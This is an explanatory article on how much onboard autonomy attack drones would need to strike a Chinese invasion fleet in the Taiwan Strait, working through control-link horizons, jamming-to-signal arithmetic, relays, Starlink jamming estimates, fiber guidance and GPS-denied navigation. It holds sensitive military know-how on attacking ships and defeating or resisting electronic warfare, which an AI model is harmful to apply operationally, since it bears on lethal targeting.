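# How much onboard autonomy Taiwanese and US drones would need in a war over the Taiwan Strait

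## What a drone can do by itself, and the waters it would cross

The Taiwan Strait separates Taiwan, a self-governing island democracy, from mainland China. China's ruling Communist Party regards the island as part of China's territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. To invade, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would have to ship tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of soldiers across open water and land them on defended beaches. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships in the Black Sea with small drone boats and has held off a larger army partly with cheap flying drones. Military planners in Taipei and Washington hope that drones, which include uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater craft, could stop a Chinese fleet too.

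Most drones in Ukraine still have a pilot, who works remotely through a control link (the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the drone and pictures back). The PLA would attack that link, mainly by jamming, which means transmitting noise so that the receiver cannot use the signal. It would also jam satellite navigation such as GPS. A drone that lost both would still have its onboard autonomy, meaning the tasks it performs with its own sensors and computer, without a person's input at that moment. How much autonomy the defenders would need depends on the task and on how far from shore the drones would fight.

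### Five tasks

It is more useful to describe a drone's autonomy by which tasks the machine does and which a person does than to rank it on a scale from remote-controlled to fully autonomous. Many such scales exist, and no two have quite the same levels. Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman who writes on military robots, argued in War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that "full autonomy" means nothing until someone names the task. For a drone that attacks ships, five tasks matter most.

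The most basic thing a drone can do by itself is stay stable. A quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, would tumble almost at once if its computer did not keep adjusting the speed of each rotor. A car's stability control does something similar when it brakes single wheels to stop a skid while the driver steers. Nearly every drone stabilizes itself, including those people call remote-controlled.

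The second task is navigating, or following a route from one place to another. A drone can fly a programmed route much as a self-driving car drives to a destination its passenger has chosen. To do so, it must be able to determine its position, usually by satellite.

The next ability is following a target that a person has already chosen. Adaptive cruise control does this on the road. The driver pulls in behind a particular car, and the system keeps its distance, slowing when that car slows. Engineers call it terminal guidance when a drone steers itself toward the chosen target through the last part of an attack.

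Finding and choosing a target is different because no person has pointed one out. A phone camera does something similar when it searches the picture for faces and focuses on one without a tap from the user. A drone would search a stretch of sea, use target recognition software to work out what kinds of objects its sensors have picked up, and choose one to attack. US policy distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones by whether they choose their own targets.

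The fifth task is coordinating with other drones. Drones form a swarm when they divide work among themselves, much as elevators in a tall office building are assigned so that one answers a call from the lobby while the rest serve other floors. A hundred drones that take off together and fly separate programmed routes are not a swarm.

A drone can do some of these tasks itself and leave the others to people. Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, describe a US Army munition that circles over an area, tracks a moving target with its own sensors and strikes it, though in most plans a soldier still selects the target and confirms the attack. Yamada and Schaefer both work for companies that sell autonomy, as they disclose. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center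 for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes Ukrainian firms that sell the tasks separately. They build small modules, each a chip with software and sometimes a camera, that add navigation, target recognition or the final approach to many kinds of drone. The same study describes an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 in which Ukraine used dozens of ground robots and flying drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines remotely, so the attack involved little autonomy even though it was entirely uncrewed.

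Researchers who catalog weapons break autonomy down by function. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) has separate headings for mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems and managing the machine's own condition. Heather Roff's dataset, which the Future of Life Institute has described, records whether each weapon has capabilities such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. Most "smart" weapons in it score high on moving by themselves and identifying targets, but few if any score high on setting goals and planning.

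A drone that does more by itself does not necessarily need more artificial intelligence. An article in War on the Rocks compares a mine to a toaster. Both can run on simple mechanical switches and work without further human input once set, though their consequences differ. A sea mine that explodes on contact selects its target without a computer. Some of the underwater weapons that analysts propose for the strait closely resemble mines.

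CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from June 2026, finds that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can reliably plan its route, choose its target and strike it on its own. Narrower functions, such as help with navigation and target recognition, are routine in Ukraine. But most drones still need the link to their operators to fly, navigate, identify a target and attack, and they drift off or crash when jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth cuts it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise found that drones with onboard machine learning could home in on a target or hold a lock, but generally needed an operator to identify the target first.

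### The strait in four zones

Hellscape is the idea of filling the strait with drones to stop an invasion. Admiral John Aquilino, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, made the name public at a conference in August 2023. *Invade Taiwan?*, from Aviation Week, reports that the concept had been in secret development for years and drew on lessons from Ukraine. Aquilino's successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, made the name famous in June 2024, when he told the Washington Post that thousands of drones would flood the strait as soon as a Chinese fleet began to cross (Taipei Times, 2024).

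The most detailed public version of the idea is *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. It reworks the idea as a defense that Taiwan could mount without US help. It gives the strait's width as 170 km. Other published figures run to 180 km or a little more, a small difference given that the coasts are not parallel. The fighting it describes takes place only in the Taiwanese half of the strait, which it divides into four zones, each with its own kinds of drone.

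| Zone | Distance from Taiwan's shore | Main drones | Range the authors want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer layer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range one-way attack drones | At least 300 km |
| | | Drone boats | 750 km |
| | | Underwater drones | 100 km |
| Middle layer | 40 to 5 km | Medium-range one-way attack drones | 50 to 100 km |
| | | Mine-laying multirotor drones | 80 km |
| Final run | Last 5 km | FPV drones, small quadcopter bombers | About 5 km for FPV drones |
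| Beach | On land | FPV drones, drone bombers, armed ground robots | About 5 km for FPV drones |

A one-way attack drone destroys itself by striking its target. In the outer zone it would look like a small, slow airplane with a warhead of 50 to 100 kg, usually too small to sink a warship but enough to wreck the radars and electronics the ship needs to do its job. Drone boats would carry much more explosive and hit at the waterline. The attackers here would meet the fleet at its strongest, with fighter aircraft overhead, missile-armed escorts, jammers and decoys. The attack would therefore mix cheap drones, decoys and a few cruise missiles, so that the escorts use up their interceptors on all of them. CNAS also expects more from the drones' own autonomy in this zone than in any other.

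The large amphibious ships would stop inside the middle zone, out of reach of Taiwan's short-range coastal weapons, and release smaller landing craft and helicopters. Multirotor drones, which are larger versions of hobby quadcopters, would lay sea mines in the landing craft's path and replace any that the PLA cleared. The mines would force the landing craft to move slowly along predictable lanes, where medium-range drones would attack them in salvos of 15 to 20, from several directions at once. Pettyjohn and Campbell also want surface-to-air missiles that circle over the strait and use optical sensors to find aircraft, to protect the minelaying drones.

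A landing craft moving at about 30 km/h would cover the last 5 km in ten minutes. At this range, defenders on the shore can see their targets. Their main weapon among drones is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft now common in Ukraine that a pilot flies using the picture from its camera. The same drones would attack soldiers and stationary landing craft on the beach, and some of the drones would be connected to their pilots by a thin cable instead of a radio link.

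The timetable of the landing matters as much as the number of ships sunk. By one estimate in the CNAS report, the Chinese navy's own amphibious ships can land about 19,000 troops in a single trip, while the Allies landed more than 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. The ships would have to make repeated trips, so if one were put out of action for a few days in the first wave, the PLA would also lose the later loads it would have carried in that time.

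All of this is a proposal. Pettyjohn and Campbell complain that, as far as public information shows, Taiwan's forces think of drones mostly as tools for surveillance and short-range attacks on troops and vehicles, and say little about drone boats or underwater drones. The zones are also designed only for a large invasion. In *Hellscape Taiwan*, a shorter article, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) concede that the concept does not address the lesser threats Taiwan faces more often. A Chinese blockade or the seizure of an outlying island would require drones to do different tasks at different distances.

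### Launching from the island and launching from far away

Where a drone is launched affects what it has to do alone. A propeller-driven attack drone cruising at 180 km/h from Taiwan's west coast would reach the far edge of the outer zone, 80 km out, in a little under half an hour. A ship moving at 30 km/h would cover about 13 km in that time, so a report of the fleet's position, speed and heading at launch would still be fairly accurate when the drone arrived. If the drone had a range of 300 km, it would also have more than an hour of flying time left to search.

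If the same drone, with bigger fuel tanks, were launched from 1,000 km away, the flight would take five and a half hours, and the ship could cross nearly the whole strait in that time. Either someone would have to send the drone updates on the ship's position during the flight, over a long link that the PLA would be trying to jam, or the drone would have to search a much larger area by itself. Small navigation errors would also have more time to build up. A faster drone would ease the problem but cost more.

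CNAS objects to the American version mainly because of its cost. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that unless US troops are already on Taiwan, they need longer-range drones, which are more expensive and therefore fewer. Paparo seems to agree about the range. The Pacific is some 8,000 miles across, and according to Brookings' *Six takeaways from commander of US Indo-Pacific Command Admiral Samuel Paparo*, he dismissed the idea that "a pocket drone that can stay airborne for an hour" would be enough there.

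American drones could be carried part of the way to Taiwan before launch. Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy's 'Hellscape' in Detail* lists submarines, surface ships, aircraft and islands as launch points, along with motherships well outside the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Some of the boats fit in a standard shipping container that a cargo plane can carry. Dayton and Connell's *Visualization* notes recent US missile and drone rotations to northern Luzon and the Batanes islands, the parts of the Philippines nearest Taiwan. Each of these options shortens the flight but moves people, ships or aircraft nearer to Chinese weapons. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) suggested that Washington consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before any war, because bringing them in under fire would be dangerous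 and would tie up scarce transport. It acknowledged that such a sensitive step carries geopolitical risk.

Taiwan has the opposite problem. Its drones start close to the fight, but so do their crews, who must first survive thousands of Chinese air and missile strikes. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that the PLA could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours in search of launchers. This is why the table shows long ranges for weapons that will fight no more than 80 km offshore. Taiwan is nearly 400 km from north to south, and a drone with extra range can start from many hiding places and approach from an unexpected direction. A boat with a 750 km range can set out from the east coast and go around the island, while the pilot of an FPV drone with a 5 km range has to be near the right beach on the right day.

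The number of drones would also make human control harder, as distance and jamming do. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in February that Taiwan's government wanted to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and more than 1,000 drone boats under a proposed special defense budget. According to CSIS's 2026 analysis, a single FPV strike in Ukraine typically occupies three to six people, including a pilot, someone to monitor sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. If the medium-range drones of the middle zone needed crews of that size, one salvo of 15 to 20 would occupy between 45 and 120 people in the same few minutes, while other salvos were also in the air. Which of the five tasks would drones have to do themselves because of jamming, lost links and sheer numbers, and which could people keep?

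## Keeping a control link across the strait

While the control link holds, a person can do everything except stabilize the drone. Over the strait, the link could fail if the curve of the Earth blocks the path between the drone's antenna and the operator's, or if a jammer overwhelms the signal. The defenders can calculate in advance where the Earth will block the link, but where jamming cuts it depends on how strong the PLA's jammers are and how close they get to the drone.

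### The horizon

Drone radios mostly use frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the sea's surface cuts them off much as it hides the hull of a distant ship. How far they reach depends on the height of both antennas:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights in meters above the sea. The formula comes from simple geometry. A straight line from an antenna at height h grazes the sea at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth as a third larger than it is. With that larger radius, about 8,500 km, the distance comes to 4.12√h km. Each antenna has its own stretch of sea up to the grazing point, and the two stretches add up. A US telecommunications standards body gives the same rule in nautical miles in its glossary entry, ATIS's *radio horizon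 range (RHR)*.

An antenna on a 10 m mast at the beach can reach a drone flying at 30 m up to about 36 km away, just short of the far edge of the middle zone. On a 500 m hill, the same antenna reaches about 115 km. But much of Taiwan's west coast is a plain with the high ground some way inland, so part of that range would be over land. An antenna on a hill 30 km behind the beach would cover about 85 km of water, just enough for the outer zone.

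The drone could climb instead. To stay in touch with the 10 m mast from 80 km away, it would have to fly at about 265 m. But a warship with a radar 25 m above the water would then have a clear line to the drone from nearly 90 km away, compared with 43 km if the drone flew at 30 m. The drone also has to come down to hit a target. If the target is 40 km from the mast, the drone drops below the horizon and loses the link at a height of about 43 m. In a steep dive, that leaves only the last second or two without an operator. If the drone flies in at 10 m to hide from radar, it loses the link 26 km from the mast and still has 14 km to fly, which takes almost five minutes at 180 km/h.

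Drone boats have a shorter control range, because the 10 m mast can reach an antenna one meter above the water only out to 17 km. Underwater drones have no radio link while submerged, since seawater absorbs the signal. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that small underwater scouts could still send short bursts with the time and the fleet's location and direction, and that some of these would probably get through jamming.

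### Why the link fails near the ship

Jamming works at the receiver. What counts is how strong the jammer's signal is there compared with the signal the receiver wants. For commands on their way to a drone, and with antennas of equal gain (gain measures how well an antenna concentrates power in one direction), the jamming-to-signal ratio is

J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

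with both distances measured to the drone. The square is there because a radio signal spreads out as it travels, and at twice the distance it covers four times the area. The course slides in U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* derive the same relation the other way up, as signal over jamming. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), where each 10 dB is a factor of ten and 0 dB means equal strength.

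Suppose a ship 33 km offshore carries a jammer ten times as powerful as the operator's transmitter on the beach. When the drone is 1 km out, it is 32 km from the ship, and the ratio of jamming to command signal at the drone is 10 × (1/32)², or about 0.01 (−20 dB). The commands are then about a hundred times stronger than the jamming. When the drone is 30 km out and 3 km from the ship, the ratio is 10 × (30/3)², or 1,000 (+30 dB). The ratio has risen about 100,000 times only because the drone has moved. The two signals are equally strong about 8 km from the beach.

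Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, works through a similar case with two ground radios 3 km apart and a jammer 4 km from one of them. At that radio, the jamming is about twice as strong as the signal. The signal matches the jamming if the other radio comes within 2.5 km, which engineers call burning through, or if the jammer moves back to 5 km. Warrington assumes that strength falls with the fourth power of distance rather than the square, because with low antennas the wave that bounces off the ground partly cancels the direct one. With antennas of equal height, this rule would change the −20 and +30 dB of the strait example to −50 and +50 dB. It suits a drone boat better than a drone flying at 30 m.

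A well-designed radio can pick out a signal weaker than the jamming, so a link may keep working even when the jamming is stronger than the signal. In one of the Air Force Academy's exercises, a missile's radio link works until the jamming is about 17 times stronger than the signal, or 12 dB. The table applies three such tolerances to the ship 33 km away.

| Jamming the drone's radio can tolerate | Distance from the beach where commands fail | Distance left to the ship | Flying time left at 180 km/h |
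|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the signal (0 dB) | 8 km | 25 km | 8 minutes |
| 17 times the signal (12 dB) | 19 km | 14 km | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 times the signal (30 dB) | 30 km | 3 km | 1 minute |

At 30 km/h, the ship would move 500 m in one minute and about 4 km in eight. After one minute without a control link, the drone would probably still have the ship in its camera's view, but after eight it might have to search for the ship. A better radio would therefore reduce the autonomy the drone needs by shortening the time it flies without a link.

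Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the PLA to carry jammers on both aircraft and ships, and perhaps smaller ones with the landing force, so assuming one jammer on one ship is optimistic.

The pilot's video travels the other way, from the drone to a receiver on the shore, which stays 33 km from the jammer. When the drone is 30 km out and transmits at the same power as the operator, the jamming is about 8 times stronger than the video at the shore, but 1,000 times stronger than the commands at the drone. If both links tolerate the same ratio of jamming to signal, the commands fail first. The operator might then see the drone approaching the wrong ship and be unable to turn it away.

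Designers can narrow that gap. Steering commands need far less data than video, which leaves more room to protect them from jamming. An aircraft with a jammer could also fly close to the beach and jam the video there.

### Better radios and antennas

Frequency hopping makes a signal harder to jam by repeatedly changing its frequency. SINCGARS, a US military radio in the Academy's slides, hops 111 times a second between 30 and 88 MHz, in a sequence shared by both ends. A jammer without the sequence can spread its power over the whole band, which leaves little on any one frequency, or it can try to follow the hops. Following is possible in principle because each hop lasts about 9 milliseconds, while a radio wave crosses 33 km in about 0.11 milliseconds. What Warrington calls a reactive jammer listens to part of the spectrum and transmits as soon as it detects a signal. It could spoil much of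 each hop if it found the new frequency quickly enough.

A related method, which GPS also uses, is direct-sequence spread spectrum. The transmitter combines the message with a fast code that looks random, which spreads the message over a wide band. The receiver applies the same code, which restores the message and spreads the jamming instead. The protection is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. If commands need 10 kilobits a second and video needs 2 megabits, and each has 20 MHz to itself, the commands gain about 33 dB of protection and the video about 10 dB. The demand for video therefore limits the protection, and twenty pilots who all want sharp live pictures use up spectrum that would otherwise protect their links.

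Directional antennas help at both ends of the link, since one that concentrates power a hundredfold in one direction adds 20 dB. On shore, a dish can follow the drone across the sky. On a straight run at the ship, an antenna in the drone's tail picks up little of the ship's jamming, because it faces the operator on shore and the jammer is in front of the drone. This advantage shrinks when drones attack from several sides, as the CNAS plan proposes, or when the jammer is in an aircraft overhead. The antenna then has to swivel to keep facing the shore as the drone turns, which adds weight and cost.

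The operator could also transmit with more power, but ten times the power adds only 10 dB, and the PLA can easily locate and bomb a strong transmitter on a beach.

### Relays

An airborne relay solves the horizon problem without having to cross the water. An aircraft over the Taiwanese coast would need to be only about 200 m up to reach a drone flying at 30 m on the far edge of the outer zone.

Jamming is harder to solve with a relay, because a relay over the coast is no nearer to the drone than the operator was. It would have to follow the drone out to sea. In the example above, a relay 20 km from the beach would be 10 km behind a drone that was 3 km from the ship. If the relay transmitted as strongly as the operator, the ratio at the drone would fall from +30 dB to about +20 dB. The relay, 13 km from the jammer, would also have to receive the commands from the beach at a ratio of about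 +14 dB. It would also be a target for the fleet's missiles.

Both sides in Ukraine now use relays heavily. The Ukrainian firm WarBirds turned a cheap reconnaissance drone into a mothership that drops quadcopters as far as 37 km away and then relays their signals, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine is deploying new drones to target Russian armor beyond radio horizon*. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a Russian company has presented a larger mothership, which the company says can be controlled from up to 150 km away by radio, mobile network or satellite.

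Russia has also fitted its Shahed-type long-range attack drones with mesh modems, radios that pass on each other's signals so that the drones form the chain. In April 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, said that these drones were flying ever deeper into Ukraine and that jamming did not always stop them (Levytska, 2026, *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones*). By then Russian operators could reach Kyiv and Odesa with them. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025), operators can still control the rest of the drones even after Ukraine has shot down 80% of them.

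That figure may not hold for a chain over the sea, because the surviving drones could be bunched together too far from shore for any of them to pass the signal on. The chain also needs a station on the ground. Russia's relies on long-range antennas on towers and high ground, according to NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks* (2026). Ukraine destroyed several relay stations in Belarus in February 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported. Two months later Beskrestnov was warning that the drones were reaching farther, so the loss evidently did not end Russia's use of relay networks.

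Taiwan's attack drones could form a similar chain on their way to the fleet. The ground antennas would be on an island under heavy bombardment, so Taiwan would need many small, mobile ones and hidden spares.

### Satellites

Satellites can relay commands to drones beyond the horizon, which has proved useful to Ukraine. Its long-range drone boats in the Black Sea have received commands through Starlink, the US company SpaceX's network of roughly 10,000 low-orbit satellites, according to The Maritime Executive's *Study* (2025).

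In late 2025, Russian forces also began putting Starlink terminals on the Molniya, a drone made partly of plywood and foam with an average range of 30 km. By January, operators, who controlled the drones in real time, were hitting trucks on a highway up to 100 km behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes these strikes and how most of them ended after SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on February 1. Within weeks, Russia was struggling to hit supply lines at those distances, a result Ukrainian jamming had not achieved.

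Russia put a commercial satellite terminal on the Molniya, one of its cheapest drones, and got a link that Ukraine found hard to jam. This also complicates a common argument about cost. The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* (2025) argues that drones able to fight the Chinese navy would need fast, jam-resistant satellite links and autonomous guidance, which would make them too expensive to use in large numbers. That may well be true if the links use military satellite equipment. For Taiwan, the more worrying questions are whether China could jam Starlink over the strait and whether the service would be available at all.

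In *Simulation research of distributed jamming against mega-constellation downlink communication transmissions*, Chinese researchers Gu, Yang and colleagues (2025) modeled a grid of jammers against the signals Starlink satellites send to users' terminals. They found that a 26 dBW (about 400-watt) jammer could suppress reception over an average of 38.5 km². The abstract does not mention Taiwan, but a South China Morning Post report, republished by Pearls and Irritations as *Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*, applies the result to the island. It divides Taiwan's area of roughly 36,000 km² by 38.5 to get 935 jammers. With weaker and cheaper jammers, the number rises to about 2,000.

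The simulation used real satellite data for 12 hours over eastern China and placed the jammers 20 km up, between 5 and 9 km apart. A jammer at that height is far closer to the terminal than a satellite at some 550 km, which gives it an advantage of nearly 30 dB at equal power. But many jammers would still be necessary, because the terminal's antenna points a narrow beam at the satellite, receives little from other directions, and keeps switching to new satellites. A dense grid makes it more likely that some jammer is close to the beam at any moment. A second Chinese paper, *LEO Satellite Downlink Distributed Jamming Optimization Method*, from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, also studies how to jam low-orbit satellites from many points.

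The figure of 935 could be too low. It doesn't allow for jammers that break down or mountains that block their signals, and Gu and colleagues call their results preliminary because SpaceX keeps details of its terminals secret. But the PLA would not have to jam the whole island to cut off drones at sea. A corridor 50 km wide and 80 km long, from the edge of the outer zone to a landing beach, covers 4,000 km². At the same area per jammer, covering it would take a little over 100. They would have to stay at 20 km for hours while transmitting at full power within reach of some of Taiwan's air defenses. That would be difficult, but much easier than keeping a thousand aloft.

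Starlink can also fail without enemy action. In August 2025, a global outage left two dozen US Navy drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour during a test, according to a Reuters report based on internal Navy documents (Jeans, 2026, *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*). A Chinese fleet moving at 30 km/h would cross most of the outer zone in that time.

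An earlier finding in the same documents may matter more for the strait. In tests in April 2025, Starlink had trouble carrying the data for several boats and flying drones at once. The Navy's safety report said that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", though it also blamed radios and a network system from two other companies. The tests involved a handful of vehicles, while the Hellscape idea involves thousands. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the risk of outages was still worth accepting for a service so cheap and widely available. That seems right for a peacetime navy with other links to fall back on. Ukraine had little choice but to rely on Starlink, and its drone units have repeatedly lost their links when the service went down, as IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh"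 radios* notes.

Taiwan has its own reasons to doubt SpaceX's satellite service. In 2024 US congressman Mike Gallagher wrote to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, raising concerns that the company was withholding service from US military personnel on the island. SpaceX disputed this, and Reuters could not establish whether the company has provided it since.

Taiwan's space agency planned two experimental communications satellites at an altitude of 600 km, according to Gosselin-Malo (2024), in *Taiwan taps satellite hookups to help down invading drones*. The Taiwanese company Tron Future was building terminals to connect anti-drone sites to low-orbit satellites by the end of 2025. Two satellites could test the technology but could not sustain communications in a war, because a satellite at 600 km stays above the horizon for at most 13 minutes on each pass, and most of its passes miss Taiwan.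 Taiwan also has a second foreign supplier, the European operator Eutelsat OneWeb, which has more than 600 satellites and a contract to provide connections in a disaster.

### Cable

A drone can also unroll a thin optical fiber behind it to carry commands and video. The link can't be jammed, works beyond the horizon, and gives off no radio signal that would let the PLA find the operator. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russian crews regularly hit vehicles 20 to 50 km behind the front in 2025, after Russian developers had fitted Molniya drones with fiber control and target-acquisition systems. In theory, that range spans the middle zone.

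But those flights were over land. A drone above the strait would trail tens of kilometers of fiber across moving water and the paths of other drones, and a single break would cut off the operator's control. Each kilometer of fiber also adds weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries. Pettyjohn and Campbell see a role for wire-guided drones only on the beach.

Fiber supply is another limit. Chinese shipments of optical fiber to Russia rose from 119,000 miles in May 2025 to 328,000 miles in August, according to Washington Post figures in *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. Ukraine got 72 miles that month. A salvo of 20 drones that each flew 40 km would use 800 km of fiber, which Taiwan would have to make or stockpile without China.

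### How long a person could stay in contact

On the beach, operators could stay in contact with a drone until it hits its target, because the distances are short enough for fiber-optic cable. The main drawback is the danger to the crews, who have to be nearby while Chinese ships and aircraft bombard the shore.

Over the last 5 km of water, fiber-optic cable may still work, but most drones would probably use radio. Short range does not by itself protect a radio link, because the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal depends on the ratio of the drone's distances from the jammer and the pilot. If a landing craft 5 km out carried a jammer ten times as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the two signals would be equally strong only 1.2 km from the beach. However, the rest of the flight would take just a couple of minutes, and a landing craft has less room for a powerful jammer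 than a warship does. Pettyjohn and Campbell still want these drones to be able to finish the attack on their own.

In the middle zone, a drone needs 11 minutes to reach a ship 33 km away. Based on the figures in the table, the operator would have contact for between three and ten of those minutes. Ten minutes of contact would require jam-resistant radios, good antennas, and a hill or an airborne relay to keep the horizon from blocking the signal. More jammers would shorten the contact time.

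In the outer zone, an operator could probably guide a drone through the first part of its flight but should not expect to still have control at the end. A satellite link might last the whole flight in good conditions. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise Taiwan not to count on long-range communications in this zone, and the attack they design needs only the fleet's general position, speed and heading.

Drones launched from 1,000 km away would spend most of the flight far from the fleet's jammers, so for hours they could receive updates on the target ship's position by satellite or aircraft. If the last update arrived 100 km from the fleet, a drone flying at 180 km/h would fly the remaining 33 minutes on its own, and the ship could move up to 17 km in that time.

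## Navigating over the sea without satellite positioning

A drone that loses its control link still has to reach the fleet. Autonomous navigation is routine with GPS, but the PLA would try to deny the drone GPS as well, and most substitutes work better over land than over water.

### Jamming and spoofing

A GPS receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. Each satellite broadcasts the time by radio, and the delay before the signal arrives gives the distance. Three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock, but its clock is cheap, so it needs a fourth to work out the clock's error. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of electronic attacks on drones, gives the same minimum of four for a position in three dimensions. The timing has to be very exact because a radio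 wave travels 300 m in a microsecond.

Jamming GPS takes little power because the satellites are about 20,000 km up. Each satellite's signal is about as strong as that of a 500-watt transmitter radiating equally in all directions. By the inverse-square rule, a one-watt jammer 900 km away is equally strong at the receiver. GPS is a spread-spectrum signal, so a receiver might still work when the jamming is 1,000 times (30 dB) stronger than the satellite signal. Even with that tolerance, a one-watt jammer would cut off GPS within about 29 km, and a 100-watt jammer within about 285 km. The horizon limits a shipborne jammer to about 43 km against a drone flying at 30 m. An aircraft at 8,000 m has line of sight to the same drone from nearly 400 km, so one over the Chinese coast could jam receivers across the whole strait.

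Spoofing sends imitation satellite signals with slightly wrong timing, so that the receiver computes a false position. The civilian GPS codes are public, while the military ones are encrypted and much harder to imitate. A drone can switch to another navigation method when its jammed receiver reports no position, but a spoofed receiver keeps reporting positions, and the drone may follow them away from the fleet. Software can compare those positions with the drone's other sensors and reject a sudden jump of 2 km. A false position that shifts by one meter every second would put the drone 600 m off course after ten minutes, and it is harder to catch because the other sensors may drift that fast too.

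An array of several small antennas helps against both. The receiver combines their signals to cancel whatever arrives from the jammer's direction while still picking up the satellites overhead. If the array weakened the jamming another thousandfold, the 100-watt jammer's reach would shrink from 285 km to 9 km. But an array of four antennas can cancel at most three jammers, and a fleet with aircraft overhead might well have more. Arrays also raise the price of drones that are supposed to be cheap enough to lose.

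### Counting from the last known position

An inertial navigation system contains accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Its computer adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up speed to get the distance from the starting point. It needs no signal from outside, so nobody can jam it. Unfortunately it adds up its own errors as well. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the error after time t is

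position error = ½ × b × t²

Gyroscope errors grow faster still. As a gyroscope drifts, the computer's estimate of which way is down tilts, and it mistakes a little of gravity for sideways acceleration. The tilt itself increases with time, so the position error grows with the cube:

position error = g × d × t³ / 6

where g is the acceleration of gravity and d is the drift in radians per second. An 80 km flight at 180 km/h takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table applies both formulas to round textbook values for two kinds of sensor. Real sensors of each kind vary a lot.

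| | Cheap sensor | Navigation-grade sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed accelerometer error | 1/1,000 of gravity | 1/20,000 of gravity |
| Assumed gyroscope drift | 10° per hour | 0.01° per hour |
| Position error after 27 minutes, from the accelerometer | 13 km | 0.6 km |
| Position error after 27 minutes, from the gyroscope | 325 km | 0.3 km |

Correcting for the Earth's curvature would lower these figures by roughly 20 to 30 percent, which would hardly help the cheap sensor, whose error is four times the length of the flight. The better sensor is off by less than a kilometer, in line with the engineers' rule of thumb of about one nautical mile of error per hour. Errors on real flights are similar in scale. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) uses data from flights near Ottawa in which a navigation-grade system was off by between 92 m and 2.2 km at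 the start of the tests.

Such systems use fiber-optic or laser gyroscopes, which are often too big and expensive even for light military vehicles, according to *Robust Extended Kalman Filter for Land Navigation* (2026). The paper proposes combining a large array of cheap chip-sized sensors. Averaging divides independent errors by the square root of the number of sensors, so a hundred of them would at best cut a 325 km error to about 32 km.

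A cheap drone navigates better with a compass and an airspeed sensor. It still uses its gyroscopes to stay level, but it estimates distance from speed and time. Wind is the main weakness of this method. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), which tests a guidance design of this kind in simulation, notes that a drone with an airspeed sensor can't determine its speed over the ground unless something else measures the wind. It also warns that a drone's sensors can agree closely with one another while its actual position is far off.

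If the drone's wind estimate is wrong by 5 m/s, its position will be off by 8 km after 27 minutes. A 2° compass error adds 2.8 km to one side. Both errors are large but far smaller than the cheap inertial sensor's, and a camera can reduce the wind error before the drone leaves land.

### Cameras over land and over water

One way a camera can help a drone navigate is visual odometry, in which software finds the same spots in successive frames and measures how far they have shifted. If the picture covers a 200 m width of ground and the spots move by a tenth of that width, the drone has flown 20 m. The errors add up along the route, though more slowly than those of a cheap inertial sensor. *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (Spagnolo, Čehovin Zajc and Dobrevski, 2026) compared several ways of matching frames from a downward-facing camera, using synthetic images.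 A recent neural network called RoMa did best, but SIFT, a method about two decades old, beat some of the newer ones. SIFT could therefore suit a cheap drone if it also runs on a weaker processor.

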